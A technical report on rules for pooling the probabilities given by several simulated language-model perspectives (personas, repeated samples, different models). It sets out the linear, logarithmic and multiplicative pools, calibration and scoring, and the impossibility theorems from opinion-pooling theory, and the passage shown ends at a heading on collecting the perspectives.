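# Choosing a rule to combine several simulated perspectives into one model output

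## Simulated perspectives and the rules that can combine them

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, can answer the same question as several characters, under several sets of instructions, or several times. The answers usually differ, so anyone who needs one probability, choice or text has to combine them, and the rule they use can change the result. Statisticians faced this problem long before language models existed, when panels of human experts gave different probabilities for the same event. They call combining these probabilities opinion pooling, and most of the rules people now apply to language models come from that work.

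### Several perspectives from one model

In this report, a *perspective* is a simulated source of an answer. The easiest way to get more perspectives is repeated sampling. A language model draws each next word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which used models to predict how individual Americans would vote, therefore queried the model several times about each voter. Answers vary more when the model also searches for information. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a forecasting system in which several agents research the same question separately, and it found single runs too unstable to rely on.

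Human guessing is a good parallel for what averaging over such runs can achieve. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed about 1.2 million guesses at the number of objects in a giant champagne glass, from competitions at Dutch casinos where many visitors guessed more than once. They split the error of each guess into three parts: a bias common to everybody, a bias peculiar to the person, and random noise. Averaging one person's guesses reduces only the noise. Averaging over people also reduces the personal biases, but neither reduces the common bias. If the noise has variance σ² and the personal biases have variance τ², the average of endless guesses from one person is as accurate as the average of single guesses from 1 + σ²/τ² people. After removing the effects of learning, they put that number at about 1.5.

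Repeated samples from one model plausibly behave like repeated guesses from one person, sharing the same bias. Persona prompts, which tell the model to answer as a particular person, are meant to vary that bias. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, tested this on a large scale by giving GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the descriptions of 2,368 economic experts and having it fill in 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. The persona forecasts were no more accurate than forecasts without a persona, and they differed little from one another. For current-year inflation, their standard deviation was 0.030 percentage points in the median round, against 0.164 among the human forecasters. Some of that similarity probably comes from the design, since Iadisernia and Camassa kept only personas that looked neutral, expert and focused on Europe,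 and put the same press release and economic data into every prompt. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) found more variation on open-ended questions, where personas changed which ideas came up first, though within a pattern characteristic of the underlying model.

The remaining option is to reword the prompt, which has had mixed results. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tried instructions such as starting from a base rate, or imagining both that the event had happened and that it had not, and found a negligible overall effect on accuracy. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that twelve different checking prompts beat the best single prompt repeated twelve times, but that merging all twelve into one long prompt did little better than the basic prompt. My best guess is that the difference in task explains the mixed results,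 since the proof prompts had the model look for different kinds of mistake, while the forecasting prompts gave it different ways to estimate the same number.

For people, too, results depend on the task. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* (Van de Calseyde and Efendić, 2025) reports three experiments with 2,884 participants, in which taking the perspective of someone who disagrees helped on hard questions and hurt on easy ones.

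### Several models, several people

Answers from different models vary more than answers from a single model, and answers from different people vary more still. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages and scored the similarity between pairs of answers to the same prompt, with 1 as the closest possible match. The average score was 0.857 for two answers from the same model, 0.750 for answers from two different models, and 0.657 for answers from two different people.

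The ordering is more trustworthy than the numbers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used the same similarity measure on other prompts and found that even answers with different ideas had a median score of 0.70 to 0.72, because they all responded to the same request. A score of 0.75 between two models is therefore weak evidence that they agree in substance. The paper also found that prompting alone reliably raised the measured diversity, so one model's default answers understate the range it can produce.

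The benefit of combining forecasts depends on whether their errors coincide. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes/no questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while earlier work on human forecasters typically gives 0.1 to 0.3. Part of the 0.77 arises because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models share the same outcome. Even two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The difference between models and people is therefore probably smaller than these figures suggest.

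In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested which models should supply the forecasts when each question gets five. They scored every way of drawing the five forecasts from five models, with at most three from any one model. The best combination used two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but leaving it out worsened the score the most because its forecasts were less like the others'. The results cover 113 questions and have no error bars, so the exact margins deserve little weight.

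### What comes out, and what the combination is for

A perspective can deliver a probability ("70% likely"), a choice ("option B") or a text, such as a paragraph of advice. Probabilities can be combined arithmetically in the most ways, while choices can only be counted. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, for example, takes the majority over an odd number of runs and keeps the size of the majority as a measure of consistency. If eight runs in ten pick an option, the 80% is how often the model picked it across those runs, and the model might well state a different probability if asked.

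Texts can't be averaged, so somebody has to select one, have a model write a new one, or print several. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, 604 compared time to a river, so a rule that returned the most typical answer would nearly always return a river metaphor. But 132 responses offered several metaphors to choose from, which is a good output if the reader wants to see the range.

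Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, distinguish two purposes for combining perspectives. Accuracy favours giving more influence to the more competent perspectives, while a fair compromise may require equal influence regardless of competence. With simulated perspectives, there is often a third aim, to cover the range of views, and a single averaged number serves it badly. If one persona puts an event at 20% and another at 40%, an answer of 30% hides the disagreement. Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, discuss rules that return the whole interval from 20% to 40% instead, and they hold that no single pooling strategy works for every occasion.

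Coverage also depends on whether the personas resemble the people they are meant to represent. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) compared the answers of two small models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, with American data from the World Values Survey. Adding demographic descriptions to the prompt did not consistently improve the match, and sometimes made it noticeably worse for groups with few respondents. Because both models were small, the result may not apply to current large models.

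### Profiles and three pooling rules

A *profile* is the list of all perspectives' reports on one question. When the reports are probability distributions, a *pooling rule* is a function that turns the profile into one distribution. P₁, …, Pₙ denote the reports, and x denotes a possible outcome.

The *linear pool* is a weighted arithmetic average, with non-negative weights that sum to one:

$$P(x) = w_1P_1(x) + \dots + w_nP_n(x)$$

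The *logarithmic pool*, or geometric pool, multiplies the reports after raising each to the power of its weight. The constant c rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$P(x) = c \, P_1(x)^{w_1} \cdots P_n(x)^{w_n}$$

The *multiplicative pool* multiplies the reports at full strength. If all perspectives started from a shared prior p, meaning the probabilities they held before looking at their own evidence, the product contains that prior n times, and the formula divides out the surplus:

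$$P(x) = c \, \frac{P_1(x) \cdots P_n(x)}{p(x)^{\,n-1}}$$

Dietrich and List trace the linear pool to Stone in 1961 "or even Laplace", and point to Genest and Zidek's 1986 survey as the classic review of the field. Dietrich proposed the general class of multiplicative pools in 2010.

Suppose two personas judge a question with three possible answers, A, B and C. The weights are equal and the prior is uniform.

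| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Persona 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Linear pool | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.398 | 0.345 | 0.257 |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.462 | 0.346 | 0.192 |

For the multiplicative pool, the products are 0.12, 0.09 and 0.05. They sum to 0.26, and dividing each by 0.26 gives the last row. The logarithmic pool takes the square roots of the same products before rescaling.

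All three rules rank A first, so the differences between them don't matter to someone who wants only a choice. Both personas give B a probability of exactly 0.3. The linear pool leaves it there, while the other two rules raise it to about 0.35. The geometric average of two unequal numbers is lower than their arithmetic average, so A and C, on which the personas disagree, get lower values, and rescaling the values to sum to 1 then raises B. The theorems about pooling depend on whether a rule should be allowed to change a probability on which the personas agree.

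The rules also handle zeros differently. If Persona 2 had given A zero probability, both product rules would return zero for A whatever Persona 1 reported. With Persona 1's report unchanged, the linear pool would still return 0.3.

When there are only two outcomes, the arithmetic is easier with *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.8 has about 1.39, and 0.3 has about −0.85. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, notes that for yes/no questions, averaging log-odds with equal weights is algebraically the same as the logarithmic pool. The multiplicative pool with an even prior adds the log-odds instead. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the linear pool gives 0.55, the logarithmic pool 0.57 and the multiplicative pool 0.63.

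The prior can matter more than any of those differences. If the shared prior was 0.2 instead of 0.5, a report of 0.3 is mild evidence *for* the event, and the corrected multiplicative pool is about 0.87. Which formula suits a profile depends largely on whether the perspectives draw on shared or private information.

### Calibration, sharpness and scores

If the aim is accuracy, the pooled probability needs to be checked against outcomes. A source has good *calibration* if events it puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time, an example from *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Good calibration alone doesn't make a source useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. These forecasts lack *sharpness*, the distance of the stated probabilities from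 the base rate. A forecaster who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and is right about both frequencies, is just as well calibrated and much sharper.

Scores measure both at once. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and the constant rain forecaster averages 0.21 while the sharper one averages 0.09. The *log score* is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. If C is the right answer in the example above, the linear pool scores 1.20, the logarithmic pool 1.36 and the multiplicative pool 1.65.

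The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecast of 0.99 for an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, but a log score of 4.6, and at a forecast of 1 the log score is infinite. Aitchison and colleagues keep every pooled forecast between 0.05 and 0.95 for this reason. Some authors flip the sign so that higher is better; *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that both conventions are in use.

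Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists a third rule alongside these two, the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which is not proper. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 expects a loss of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 from reporting 1.

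Aitchison and colleagues quote an identity from the 1990s that also gives the exact benefit of averaging under the Brier score. The squared error of an equal-weight average equals the average squared error of its members minus the average squared distance of the members from their mean. Suppose the reports are again 0.3 and 0.8, and the event happens. The members' squared errors are 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.265. Each report is 0.25 from the mean of 0.55, so subtracting 0.0625 leaves 0.2025, the squared error of 0.55. Averaging identical reports does not reduce the error.

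The same identity holds for forecasts of quantities, and it shows how little averaging can help the central-bank personas. With their spread of 0.030, averaging could reduce their mean squared error by at most 0.0009 (the spread squared) in a typical round. With the human panel's spread of 0.164, the limit is 0.027, about thirty times as much.

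## Properties a combining rule can and cannot have together

A designer with hundreds of past questions can test every pooling rule on them and keep the one that scores best. A designer without such a record can instead list the requirements a sensible rule should meet, which statisticians call axioms, and find out which rules meet them. Dietrich and List point out that a list of axioms can leave one family of rules, several families or none. For probabilities over three or more outcomes, there are four reasonable-looking axioms that no rule can satisfy together.

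The two personas from the previous section can serve as a test case, again with equal weights and a uniform prior. Persona 1 assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to answers A, B and C, and Persona 2 assigns 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

### Agreement and zeros

*Unanimity preservation* means that if all perspectives report the same distribution, the pool returns that distribution. The linear and logarithmic pools satisfy it because their weights sum to one, but the multiplicative pool doesn't. If two personas both report 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the multiplicative pool squares those numbers and rescales them, so the first option's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.78. The output can then be more confident than any of the personas. That is a fault if the personas are rewordings of the same knowledge, because their agreement adds no evidence, but it can be right if each persona has evidence that the others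 lack.

Elkin and Pettigrew also define a stronger, local version, which requires a pool to preserve agreement about a single event even if the perspectives disagree about everything else. The logarithmic pool fails this requirement because it raises the probability of B from the agreed 0.3 to 0.345. A user who can see the individual reports might question the increase. The result also violates *boundedness*, the requirement that a pooled probability lie between the lowest and highest reports.

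The shift can be far larger when reports contain zeros. Suppose one persona splits its probability evenly between A and B, and another splits it evenly between B and C. Each gives B a probability of 0.5, but B is the only outcome whose product isn't zero, so the logarithmic pool makes B certain. If each persona has grounds for ruling out the outcome it gives zero, that certainty is correct. But a model may write "0%" for an option that is only unlikely. If a third persona splits its probability between A and C, every product is zero and the rule gives no result. For this reason, Dietrich and List define the logarithmic pool only for reports without zeros.

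*Zero preservation* is a weaker requirement that the pool give an event zero probability if every perspective does. All three pools satisfy it wherever they give a result. Designers sometimes break it on purpose, as Aitchison and colleagues did when they kept every pooled forecast between 0.05 and 0.95. A system with that safeguard can never treat an option as impossible, even if every persona does. The safeguard is usually worth this drawback when forecasting an uncertain event, but it makes no sense for an option that contradicts itself.

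### One event at a time

*Eventwise independence* requires that the pooled probability of an event depend only on the perspectives' probabilities for that event. *Marginalization* requires that merging outcomes before pooling give the same result as merging them afterwards. Dietrich and List credit McConway with proving in 1981 that the two requirements are equivalent.

We can test them by merging B and C into a single outcome, "not A". Persona 1 now reports 0.6 for A and 0.4 for "not A", and Persona 2 reports 0.2 and 0.8. The linear pool still gives A 0.40. The logarithmic pool moves A from 0.398 to 0.380, although neither persona's probability for A has changed. If the designer again assumes an even prior, now over two outcomes, the multiplicative pool moves A from 0.462 to 0.273. Much of that fall comes from the prior for A rising from one third to one half. Keeping that prior at one third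 gives 0.429, which still differs from 0.462.

The product rules lower A because merging B and C hides a disagreement. Persona 2 favours C, which Persona 1 considers unlikely. As long as B and C are separate, that conflict counts against C and indirectly helps A. Once they are merged, both personas support "not A" to some degree. The forum post *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* explains the problem in terms of evidence. The strength of an expert's evidence for "not A" is an average of its strength for B and for C, weighted by their prior probabilities, so two people with different priors would summarize the same expert's evidence differently.

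If a persona system's combining rule fails this axiom, whoever writes the answer options can change the result. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of two people who both put "no rain" at one half but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. The logarithmic pool gives "no rain" a probability of exactly one half if the options are "rain" and "no rain", and slightly more if they separate heavy from light rain. Dietrich and List see this as a risk of manipulation, since an agenda setter could change the probability of snow by adding hail to the list. In a language-model system, the cause is more likely to be an editor who tidies the options or a model that writes its own. The pooled probability of an event then differs between two versions of a question even though the individual reports for that event are the same. A designer can check for this by merging outcomes in stored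 reports and pooling again.

Eventwise independence is also convenient because the system can ask each persona about only one event and average the answers. A logarithmic pool over several outcomes needs the whole distribution from every persona.

Elkin and Pettigrew motivate the axiom by arguing that a group's probability for a coin landing heads shouldn't depend on what its members think about global temperatures. That example gives little reason to prefer the linear pool. If each persona treats the coin and the temperature as unrelated, its joint probabilities are products of a coin part and a temperature part, and so are the logarithmic pool's. The personas' views on temperature then don't affect the pooled probability of heads. The logarithmic pool can violate the axiom for connected outcomes, such as competing answers to one question.

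### Why only averages remain

With three or more outcomes, the linear pools are the only rules that satisfy eventwise independence and unanimity preservation for every profile. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) published versions of this theorem that assume zero preservation instead of unanimity preservation. The result is surprising because eventwise independence seems to let the designer use any formula for each event.

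The proof uses a formula, D, that turns the perspectives' probabilities for an event into the pooled probability. Eventwise independence guarantees that every event has such a formula, though different events could still have different ones. Unanimity preservation means that if all perspectives give an event probability x, its formula returns x, so an event that all perspectives give probability zero has a pooled probability of zero.

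Next, let each perspective i give A some probability xᵢ, give B zero and give C the rest. The pooled probability of "A or B" must equal the pooled probability of A plus that of B, and B's is zero. So the formula for "A or B" gives the same results as the formula for A. Swapping A and B shows that it also gives the same results as the formula for B, so all events share a single formula.

Finally, let the perspectives give A the probabilities xᵢ and B the probabilities yᵢ, with the remainder on C again. Since the probabilities of A and B must add up to that of "A or B",

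$$D(x_1+y_1, \dots, x_n+y_n) = D(x_1, \dots, x_n) + D(y_1, \dots, y_n)$$

The only functions that satisfy this equation and are never negative are weighted sums, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with non-negative weights. If every perspective gives an event probability 1, the combined probability must also be 1, so the weights sum to 1 and the rule is a linear pool.

The proof requires a third outcome to hold the leftover probability. For a single yes/no question, the equation only requires the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to sum to one. Many formulas satisfy this, including the logarithmic pool, so a designer who asks only isolated yes/no questions can use that pool without violating either axiom.

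The theorem also rules out giving a persona more weight on the events it knows most about. Suppose the designer considers Persona 1 an authority on A and gives it a weight of 0.8 there, but keeps equal weights for B and C. A then gets 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52, while B and C get 0.3 each, and the total is 1.12. Rescaling brings the total to 1 but lowers B to 0.268, even though both personas gave it 0.3. It also makes the result for B depend on the personas' probabilities for A. A designer can still use a persona's expertise by varying the weights from one question to the next, as long as they stay the same for all outcomes of a question.

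If a rule must satisfy eventwise independence but need not preserve unanimity, the pool can also include a fixed distribution that doesn't come from any perspective. For example, it can give 90% of the weight to the personas' average and 10% to a historical base rate. This pulls the output towards the base rate even when the personas all agree, which is sometimes the purpose.

A persona system usually collects judgments on a few connected statements, not on every combination of events they allow. The theorem also holds for many such lists. In *Consensus in Motion*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025) prove a version for lists with more than four uncertain statements, counting negations, as long as the statements don't form a single chain in which each implies the next. Under their unanimity condition, if every perspective could be certain of a statement given what it reported, the pooled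 result must also allow certainty. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* adds that for an even larger class of lists, the same formula must still be used for all events, though it need not be linear.

The exception for chains matters in practice because forecasters often ask about thresholds. For example, "inflation above 4%" implies "inflation above 3%", which implies "inflation above 2%". A designer can average the log-odds separately at each threshold, and the combined probability of passing a higher threshold will never exceed that of passing a lower one. So the axioms don't require the linear pool for these questions.

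### When news arrives

A rule has *external Bayesianity* if updating every perspective on the same new evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. In a persona system, the first order means adding a news item to every persona's prompt before combining their answers, and the second means combining the old answers and then updating the combined answer on the news.

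Suppose the news is that C is wrong, so C is deleted and the other two probabilities are rescaled. If the personas update first, Persona 1 gives A 0.667 and Persona 2 gives it 0.4, for an average of 0.533. If the designer averages first, A has 0.40 and B has 0.30, and deleting C gives A 0.40/0.70, or 0.571. A system that acts on anything above 0.55 would act only if the designer averaged first. The logarithmic pool gives A 0.536 in either order.

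The logarithmic pool passes for all evidence, not just for news that rules out an outcome. Let L(x) stand for how probable the evidence would be if x were the true outcome. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by L(x) and rescales. Updating first and pooling afterwards therefore gives, before the final rescaling,

$$\prod_i \left[P_i(x)\,L(x)\right]^{w_i} = L(x)^{w_1+\dots+w_n}\prod_i P_i(x)^{w_i} = L(x)\prod_i P_i(x)^{w_i}$$

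The weights sum to one, so L(x) appears exactly once, just as it does if one pools first.

The multiplicative pool gives each perspective a weight of 1, so if n perspectives update on the same evidence before pooling, the product includes its likelihood L(x) n times. This is harmless if the evidence only rules out outcomes, because zeros and ones don't change when multiplied by themselves, but it changes the result for weaker evidence. Suppose both personas read a memo that is twice as probable if A is true as it is otherwise. The multiplicative pool gives A 0.632 if the designer pools first and 0.774 if the personas read the memo first, because reading first counts the memo twice. Including the memo in the shared prior, so that the pool divides it out once, would correct this. The corresponding results are 0.571 and 0.542 for the linear pool, and 0.570 in both cases for the logarithmic pool.

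Genest showed in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, only the logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) then characterized all externally Bayesian rules in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*. As Dietrich and List explain, these include logarithmic pools whose weights vary with the profile, as long as the weights stay the same when all perspectives update on the same evidence. Pennock and Wellman (2013) overstate the result in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* when they say, without regularity conditions, that any externally Bayesian rule that preserves unanimity must be a logarithmic pool.

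The linear pool fails because updating after pooling changes the personas' weights. Elkin and Pettigrew present a 1968 theorem of Raiffa's that when a linear pool is updated on news, each perspective's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability it had given to the news. Here the news is "not C", to which Persona 1 had given a probability of 0.9 and Persona 2 had given 0.5, so the equal weights become 0.64 and 0.36. Averaging the updated reports with these weights gives 0.571. Updating first and then averaging with equal weights leaves out this adjustment.

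Raiffa's formula also shows when the order doesn't matter. For two perspectives, news E and an event X, pooling first and updating first differ by

$$\frac{w_1w_2\,\left[P_1(E)-P_2(E)\right]\left[P_1(X\mid E)-P_2(X\mid E)\right]}{w_1P_1(E)+w_2P_2(E)}$$

where P(X | E) is the probability of X once E is known. The difference vanishes only if the perspectives agree on how likely the news was, or agree on X given the news, or if one of them has all the weight. Elkin and Pettigrew attribute this result to Madansky in 1964. It extends to larger panels, since all perspectives but one could happen to give the same report. A linear pool that is externally Bayesian for every profile must therefore be a *dictatorship*, a rule that always returns the report of one fixed perspective.

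For three or more outcomes, no rule except a dictatorship can have unanimity preservation, eventwise independence and external Bayesianity together. A rule with the first two properties has to be a linear pool, and an externally Bayesian linear pool has to be a dictatorship. Pennock and Wellman credit this impossibility theorem to another of Genest's papers from 1984.

The theorem would not be a problem if a dictatorship were acceptable. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a case where it is, in which the head of an intelligence organization has read every report that the individual officers have seen. Similarly, if a designer believes that one perspective has all the documents and the others have only parts of them, it is sensible to return that perspective's answer, and the designer doesn't need a panel.

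A similar problem with order arises when the reported probabilities don't sum to one. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, considers an expert who gives an event 0.5 and its opposite 0.1, and another who gives them 0.2 and 0.6. Rescaling each report and then averaging with equal weights gives the event 0.542, while averaging first and then rescaling gives 0.5. The logarithmic pool gives about 0.56 in either order. Pettigrew shows that order doesn't matter for the linear pool if reports are repaired by adding the same amount to every probability instead of rescaling. A system that uses the linear pool on raw model outputs should therefore specify its repair method in advance, or two programmers could get different results from the same reports.

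### Independence that everyone agrees on

*Preservation of probabilistic independence* requires that if two events are independent under every perspective, they are also independent under the pool. Two events are independent if learning whether one occurs wouldn't change the probability of the other. The requirement matters when a system assesses several risks at once and somebody wants the chance that they all occur.

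In Pennock and Wellman's example, one agent gives each of two events a probability of 0.5, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.6. Both consider the events independent. With equal weights, the linear pool gives the events probabilities of 0.65 and 0.55 and a joint probability of 0.365. If the events were independent under the pool, their joint probability would be 0.3575. For two such perspectives, the gap is always the product of the two weights and the differences between their probabilities for each event, here 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0075.

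That gap is small, but it grows quickly with disagreement. If an optimistic persona gives each of two suppliers a 10% chance of failing and a pessimistic one gives each a 90% chance, the linear pool puts the chance that both fail at 41%. Each supplier's pooled chance of failing is 50%, so independence would make the joint chance 25%. A designer can detect the problem by comparing the pooled joint probability with the product of the pooled individual probabilities, and can avoid it by pooling each event separately and multiplying the results.

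Whether 41% is wrong depends on what the weights mean. A linear pool describes the beliefs of someone who thinks exactly one perspective is right and treats each weight as the probability that the corresponding perspective is right. If the first supplier fails, that person has evidence that the pessimist is right, and so a reason to expect the second to fail too. The correlation is then justified, for the same reason that the weights shift after news.

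*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli, 2013) shows that an agent who averages two views can accept bets that lose money on average when the truth lies between them. Suppose one view says a coin lands heads 10% of the time, the other says 50%, and both treat the tosses as independent. An agent who averages them gives two heads a probability of 0.13 and heads followed by tails 0.17. The agent would therefore consider it fair to buy, for $13, a ticket that pays $100 on two heads, and to sell, for $25.50, a ticket that pays $150 on heads followed by tails. If the coin really lands heads 30% of the time, the agent loses an average of $10 per pair of bets. The agent loses on average at every frequency strictly between 10% and 50% and breaks even at exactly 10% or 50%.

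In persona panels, the true value probably lies between the personas' numbers more often than it exactly matches one of them. If so, the correlations that a linear pool introduces are mostly artefacts, and a system shouldn't rely on them.

The logarithmic pool is better at preserving independence, but it doesn't always do so. In Pennock and Wellman's example, it gives the two events probabilities of about 0.667 and 0.551 and their joint occurrence 0.367, which is exactly the product. It always preserves independence if the reports cover only two events. If they also cover a third event that depends on both, the pool will in general make the first two correlated, even though every perspective treats them as independent. More generally, if all perspectives agree that an event is independent of everything else in the model given certain known facts, the logarithmic pool preserves that conditional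 independence.

Pennock and Wellman cite a 1987 theorem by Genest and Wagner about rules that, like the three pools, compute a number for each outcome from the perspectives' probabilities for that outcome and then rescale. With five or more outcomes, the only such rules that preserve every independence are dictatorships. Dietrich and List doubt that a rule should have to preserve every independence, because two events can be independent in somebody's probabilities by numerical accident. They would preserve only the independences that reflect the causal structure. Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, recommend the linear pool even though it loses independence between priors, because it preserves agreement about the evidence and other rules don't.

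### Which requirement to give up

Kyburg and Pittarelli would drop marginalization. In their example, a man wants to know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California and asks two professors. To find out whether either is a crank, he also asks whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The professors give New Jersey probabilities of 0.85 and 0.9, but the second is certain that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The man would probably weight the professors equally if he had only their answers about residence, but with all the answers he should ignore the second professor. A rule that satisfies marginalization can't use the extra answer, because it has to return the same probability for New Jersey with or without it.

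Persona systems can also include control questions, for example to check whether a persona has misread its instructions. A designer can use the answers to set each persona's weight, then average the personas' answers to the main question. The procedure as a whole violates marginalization, but answer options can still be merged or split without changing the results for the other options. The Nixon example is therefore a good argument against ignoring control questions, but a weaker one against applying marginalization to answer options.

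The hidden conflict over C is more serious because the lost information concerns the question itself. Kyburg and Pittarelli cite the statistician Dennis Lindley for the general point that full reports contain more information than merged ones. Dietrich and List add that some merged events, such as "snow or wind", are artificial. It is hard to see why the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on what people think about that combination and not on what they think about snow and wind separately.

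*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (Yang, 2024) argues for dropping external Bayesianity, the requirement that pooling opinions and then updating them give the same result as updating first and then pooling. Alice thinks there is a 10% chance of a mild disease outbreak and a 90% chance of none, while Bob is certain of a severe one. Both then learn that there is an outbreak, so Alice becomes certain that it is mild and Bob remains certain that it is severe. Someone who trusts them equally and sees only these updated opinions would give each possibility 50%. Someone who saw the earlier opinions would trust Alice less, because she thought an outbreak unlikely. An equal-weight linear pool of the earlier opinions, updated on the news, gives "mild" only 9%. The logarithmic pool gives no result for these numbers, because either Alice or Bob assigns zero probability to each outcome.

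Yang instead proposes *weak commutativity*. This axiom requires pooling and updating to give the same result in either order when the experts agree on the probability of every outcome that the news rules out. In that case, the news is no evidence of who was the better forecaster. The two personas agree on the probability of B, so after learning "not B", the linear pool gives A a probability of 0.571 in both orders. Yang proves that the linear pools are exactly the rules that satisfy weak commutativity, two unanimity conditions, and the sure-thing principle. Under the sure-thing principle, a choice between two options shouldn't depend on the cases in which they have the same result.

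Gordienko and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for news that arrives in stages. As long as each item comes from a set of statements whose probabilities everyone agreed on in advance, the linear pool is the same whether pooling happens before or after updating, and people still agree on the statements' probabilities after each update. In their example, three people disagree about immigration policy but all give a 0.7 probability to the claim that an ageing population is straining healthcare and pensions. When they learn that the claim is true, pooling before or after the update gives the same probabilities for everything else.

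Weak commutativity shows that the linear pool isn't irrational, but the order of pooling and updating still matters in practice because news usually surprises some personas more than others. The better order depends on what the personas represent. When they represent rival hypotheses about the world, a persona that expected the wrong thing should lose influence, which happens automatically if the designer pools first. But a wrong prediction shouldn't reduce the influence of personas representing groups of people who each have a right to equal influence, so for them the designer should update first or use the logarithmic pool. Dietrich and List also warn that when the order matters, whoever controls the timing of a disclosure can steer the result.

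Both proposals still assume that the pooled opinion should behave like the opinion of one rational agent. An approach that Pennock and Wellman trace to Lindley in 1985 drops that assumption. A single decision-maker, the "supra-Bayesian", treats the reports as data and applies Bayes' rule to them:

$$P(x \mid \text{reports}) \propto P(\text{reports} \mid x)\,P(x)$$

Only the decision-maker has to be consistent, so the group need not be. Suppose that on past questions where all personas gave a probability of 70%, the event happened 85% of the time. The next time they all give 70%, the decision-maker can answer 85%, although that violates unanimity preservation.

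The supra-Bayesian approach suits simulated personas better than it suits a committee, because committee members may have to stand behind a joint opinion, while with personas only the users need a coherent answer. The first factor in the formula, the probability of every possible profile given each outcome, is hard to estimate. Ten personas that each choose among eleven round percentages can produce about 26 billion profiles, too many to estimate their probabilities from past questions without strong simplifying assumptions. Under some of those assumptions, the supra-Bayesian's answer is one of the ordinary pooling formulas.

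The table compares the three pools with a dictatorship. It assumes three or more outcomes, weights that don't depend on the profile, and at least two perspectives with positive weight in each pool. The product rules also require reports without zeros, except in the row on zero preservation, where they only need at least one outcome to which every perspective gives a positive probability. The table has separate rows for two versions of the externally Bayesian axiom. Elkin and Pettigrew count the multiplicative pool as externally Bayesian because they consider only news that rules out outcomes, while Dietrich and List's version also covers weaker evidence.

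| Property | Linear | Logarithmic | Multiplicative, fixed prior | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity preservation, whole report | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Unanimity preservation, single event | yes | no | no | yes |
| Eventwise independence and marginalization | yes | no | no | yes |
| Zero preservation | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| External Bayesianity, news that rules out outcomes | no | yes | yes | yes |
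| External Bayesianity, weaker shared evidence | no | yes | no | yes |
| Weak commutativity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Preservation of every agreed independence | no | no | no | yes |

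## Collecting the perspectives before combining them

The axioms take the profile as given, but a designer also chooses how to collect the reports. Ten personas that have read one another's answers will probably agree more than ten that haven't, and the numbers alone don't show whether the personas agreed independently. Organizers of human expert panels have dealt with this problem since the 1950s, and their protocols mostly regulate what each expert sees and when.

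### Four protocols for human experts

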